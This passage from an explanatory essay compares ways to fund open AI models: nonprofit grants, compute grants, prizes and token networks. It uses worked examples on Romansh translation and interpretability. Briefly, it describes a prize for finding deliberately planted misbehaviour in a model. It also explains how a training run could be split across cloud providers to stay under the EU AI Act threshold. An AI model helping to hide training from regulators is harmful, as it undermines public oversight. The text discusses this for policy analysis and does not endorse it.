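Donors can change their minds, however. Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is replacing general annual funding with grants for specific proposals. People familiar with its plans told GeekWire that it would favour practical applications over building models. GeekWire found that at least ten Ai2 staff left for Microsoft in 2026, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2's board chair said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside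 of a nonprofit". Ai2 has continued to release models, including five small ones on November 30 for studying how language models learn. Still, such departures hurt a public project much as a falling token price hurts a network.

### Computing grants and prizes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US pilot programme that began in January 2024, matches researchers with computing time from government agencies and technology companies. Europe's AI Factories similarly give researchers and small companies access to public supercomputers, and the EU had selected 19 by October 2025. Applicants get access to machines instead of money they can spend freely, so there is fairly little to gain from fraud, and the funder doesn't have to rely on a currency holding its value. But computing grants don't guarantee open results, since an AI Factory can also support a start-up's private model.

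Prizes pay only after someone has succeeded. The Vesuvius Challenge offered $700,000 in 2023 to whoever could read four passages from a burnt Roman scroll without unrolling it. Three students won by training models to detect ink in X-ray scans. Smaller prizes rewarded people for publishing their tools, so competitors could build on each other's work before the deadline.

| Scheme | Money | Output | Openness | Who decides |
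|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 10 million card-hours and CHF 20 million for the wider initiative | Models with up to 70 billion parameters | Weights, data, code and recipes | Swiss public institutions |
| Olmo | $152 million over five years for the wider project | Models with up to 32 billion parameters, and research tools | Weights, data, code and logs | Ai2, within its funders' terms |
| NAIRR and AI Factories | Computing time | Many separate projects | Varies | Expert reviewers |
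| Vesuvius Challenge | $700,000 main prize | Readable text from a sealed scroll | Published code | Organizers and scholars of ancient texts |
| Covenant-72B | Emission worth an estimated $2–5 million | A model with 72.7 billion parameters | Weights and earlier copies | Covenant AI, validators and token holders |

### When paying by result works

The Vesuvius Challenge suited a prize because experts could check an entry in days, and nobody could produce convincing ancient Greek without finding real ink. The organizers also had the money ready in dollars. Payment by measured result works best when checking the work takes much less effort than doing it, a high score is hard to get without doing the job, and the budget doesn't depend on a token's price.

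Benchmarks for language models often fail the second condition. Ettinger and colleagues point to research in which the training data already contained the test questions. Rewarding a model at random then raised its score as much as rewarding it for correct answers. A funder who pays based on such a score may be paying for answers the model has memorized.

The budget matters because researchers pay rent and salaries in ordinary money. A university could not responsibly hire anyone for three years on a grant paid in TAO, which lost more than half its value between spring and December 2026.

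Prizes also put the financial risk on the people doing the work. If ten equally good teams compete for $700,000, each will win $70,000 on average. None can afford to spend much more than that unless it has other reasons to enter.

### Example: a model for a small language

Xu and colleagues tested how well several models translate German into Sursilvan, the most widely used variety of Romansh. They used an automatic score and also asked bilingual people to rate translations without knowing which model had produced them. Suppose a funder pays $10,000 for each point:

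| Model | Automatic score | Payment | Human rating | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 62.2 | $622,000 | 77.1 | $771,000 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.4 | $514,000 | 51.8 | $518,000 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 32.7 | $327,000 | 0 | $0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 31.4 | $314,000 | 3.5 | $35,000 |

Under the automatic score, Ministral's developer would earn more than half as much as the Apertus team for translations that human raters found worthless. The raters came from the Apertus team and its contacts, so an outside panel would be better, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

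The automatic score may also penalize good work. The smaller Apertus model's score for translating English into Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 54.9 to 8.2 between versions. One possible reason, and one a person would notice at once, is that the new version writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which Serbs also use.

Human checks are affordable here. If three people spend two minutes on each of 500 passages, the work takes 50 hours and costs $3,000 at $60 an hour. A prize could therefore work, with unpublished passages and raters chosen by a Romansh language organization. But two linguists and a programmer can't wait a year for their money, so smaller payments for intermediate steps, such as a corrected dictionary or a set of recorded conversations, would help.

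A computing grant fails in a different way, because it provides graphics cards when the scarce resources are Romansh text and the time of people who speak the language. An ordinary grant can pay for text and speakers' time, but the team gets the same money even if the model turns out badly.

A token network has the most trouble of these funding methods. It needs raters who speak Romansh and aren't secretly miners, so it has to approve each one, and in a community this small many of them will know each other. If it scores miners every hour, it soon runs out of unpublished passages to test them on. It also has few customers, so its budget depends on investors, most of whom can't read the results.

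### Example: an interpretability study

In 2026 two researchers used Olmo to find out which training text had taught it to reason about social situations. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that writing rich in dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence. The study needed Olmo's published training data, which a model with open weights alone would not have provided.

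A funder has no obvious score for measuring what this finding is worth. One could check it by retraining the model without the dialogue and testing it again, but that might cost more than the study. The check would be much cheaper with the smallest model in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which has only 275 million parameters, though the result may not hold for a large model.

Even if a token network could check findings cheaply and accurately, paying for every confirmed finding would encourage miners to submit thousands of true but trivial ones, such as the finding that recipes improve a model's answers about cooking. Validators would have to judge which findings matter, and Bittensor's rules would reward the validators who best predicted the majority's opinion.

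A prize can work for a narrower question. A funder could secretly train a model to misbehave in certain situations and pay whoever identifies those situations. The funder knows the answer, so checking is easy. But researchers may get good at finding planted faults, which could be simpler than accidental ones.

For open-ended work, an ordinary grant is the best of these options, because it pays researchers' salaries even when they find nothing, and a well-documented failure can keep others from repeating it. But reviewers have to pick people before seeing results, which favours established laboratories. A computing grant is a useful addition but doesn't pay for the months a researcher spends making sense of the data. A funder could also set aside part of the budget to pay an independent team to try to reproduce the most important findings.

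### Paying strangers without a tradable token

Most of the useful mechanisms in token networks also work with ordinary money. A funder with $1 million for a Romansh model could pay $400,000 in advance, $400,000 when the model passes the human test and $200,000 after it has run reliably for a year. The withheld money serves as a deposit, so a small team doesn't need savings to take part.

Approving contributors also discourages cheating, because a university that signs a contract has a reputation to lose and can't rejoin under another name. Approval doesn't ensure a good model, as Consilience 40B showed, and it excludes capable people who don't belong to an institution. A funder could let newcomers start with small jobs that it checks often, then give them larger ones.

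The same approach could support joint training. The method that cut Covenant-72B's data transfers is public, so 20 universities with eight graphics cards each could use it. Renting 160 cards for 91 days at $3 to $5 per card-hour would cost $1.0 million to $1.7 million, and the funder would know the price before starting. But a single data centre could probably train an equally good model in fewer card-hours, so joint training makes sense mainly when the universities already own the cards.

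Sensitive data may be a better reason to train in several places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that people and organizations could contribute to a model without handing over their private data. A group of hospitals might agree to that when it would refuse to pool its patients' records. (The changes that each hospital sends can still reveal something about its data, so this needs additional protection.)

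Without a token, a public funder could not draw on speculators' money and would be slower to replace contributors who leave. Losing speculators' money is serious if no government or donor is willing to pay, and that is when the case for tokens is strongest.

### Regulating training that has no single operator

Advocates value a network that nobody can switch off, but the same feature is a problem for regulators. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates computers in several places, from decentralized training, in which a community supplies the computers and nobody is in charge. A regulator can still go to the organization that runs distributed training, but a fully decentralized network might have nobody to receive an order like the one Anthropic got in June.

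Scattered training could also help developers avoid attention. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is one of these if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could divide a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP evenly among four cloud companies. The threshold would apply to the total, but each company would see only a quarter of it. Kryś and colleagues suggest that unusual traffic between the sites could reveal the connection, but cloud companies would have to share information. Machines that exchange data only every half hour or so also leave fewer traces.

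This is mostly a concern for the future. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the computing set as the EU's threshold. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that the largest runs still need data centres too big to hide, and will need more computing in future. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls on chips to keep working, because spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number needed. They are more worried about the later stages of training, which suit slow connections better and can add a lot of ability to an existing model.

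None of the networks had removed central control when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B did not change that. Covenant AI chose the training text, Cloudflare stored the files and three keyholders could change Bittensor's software, so a regulator would have had several people to contact. If a network removes central control, neither a regulator nor a public funder will have anyone to contact when a model the funder paid for turns out to be dangerous. Open weights carry part of the same risk, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. But serving a large model to many people takes specialized hardware, usually in a data centre with an owner, and Kryś and colleagues think governments can still intervene there.
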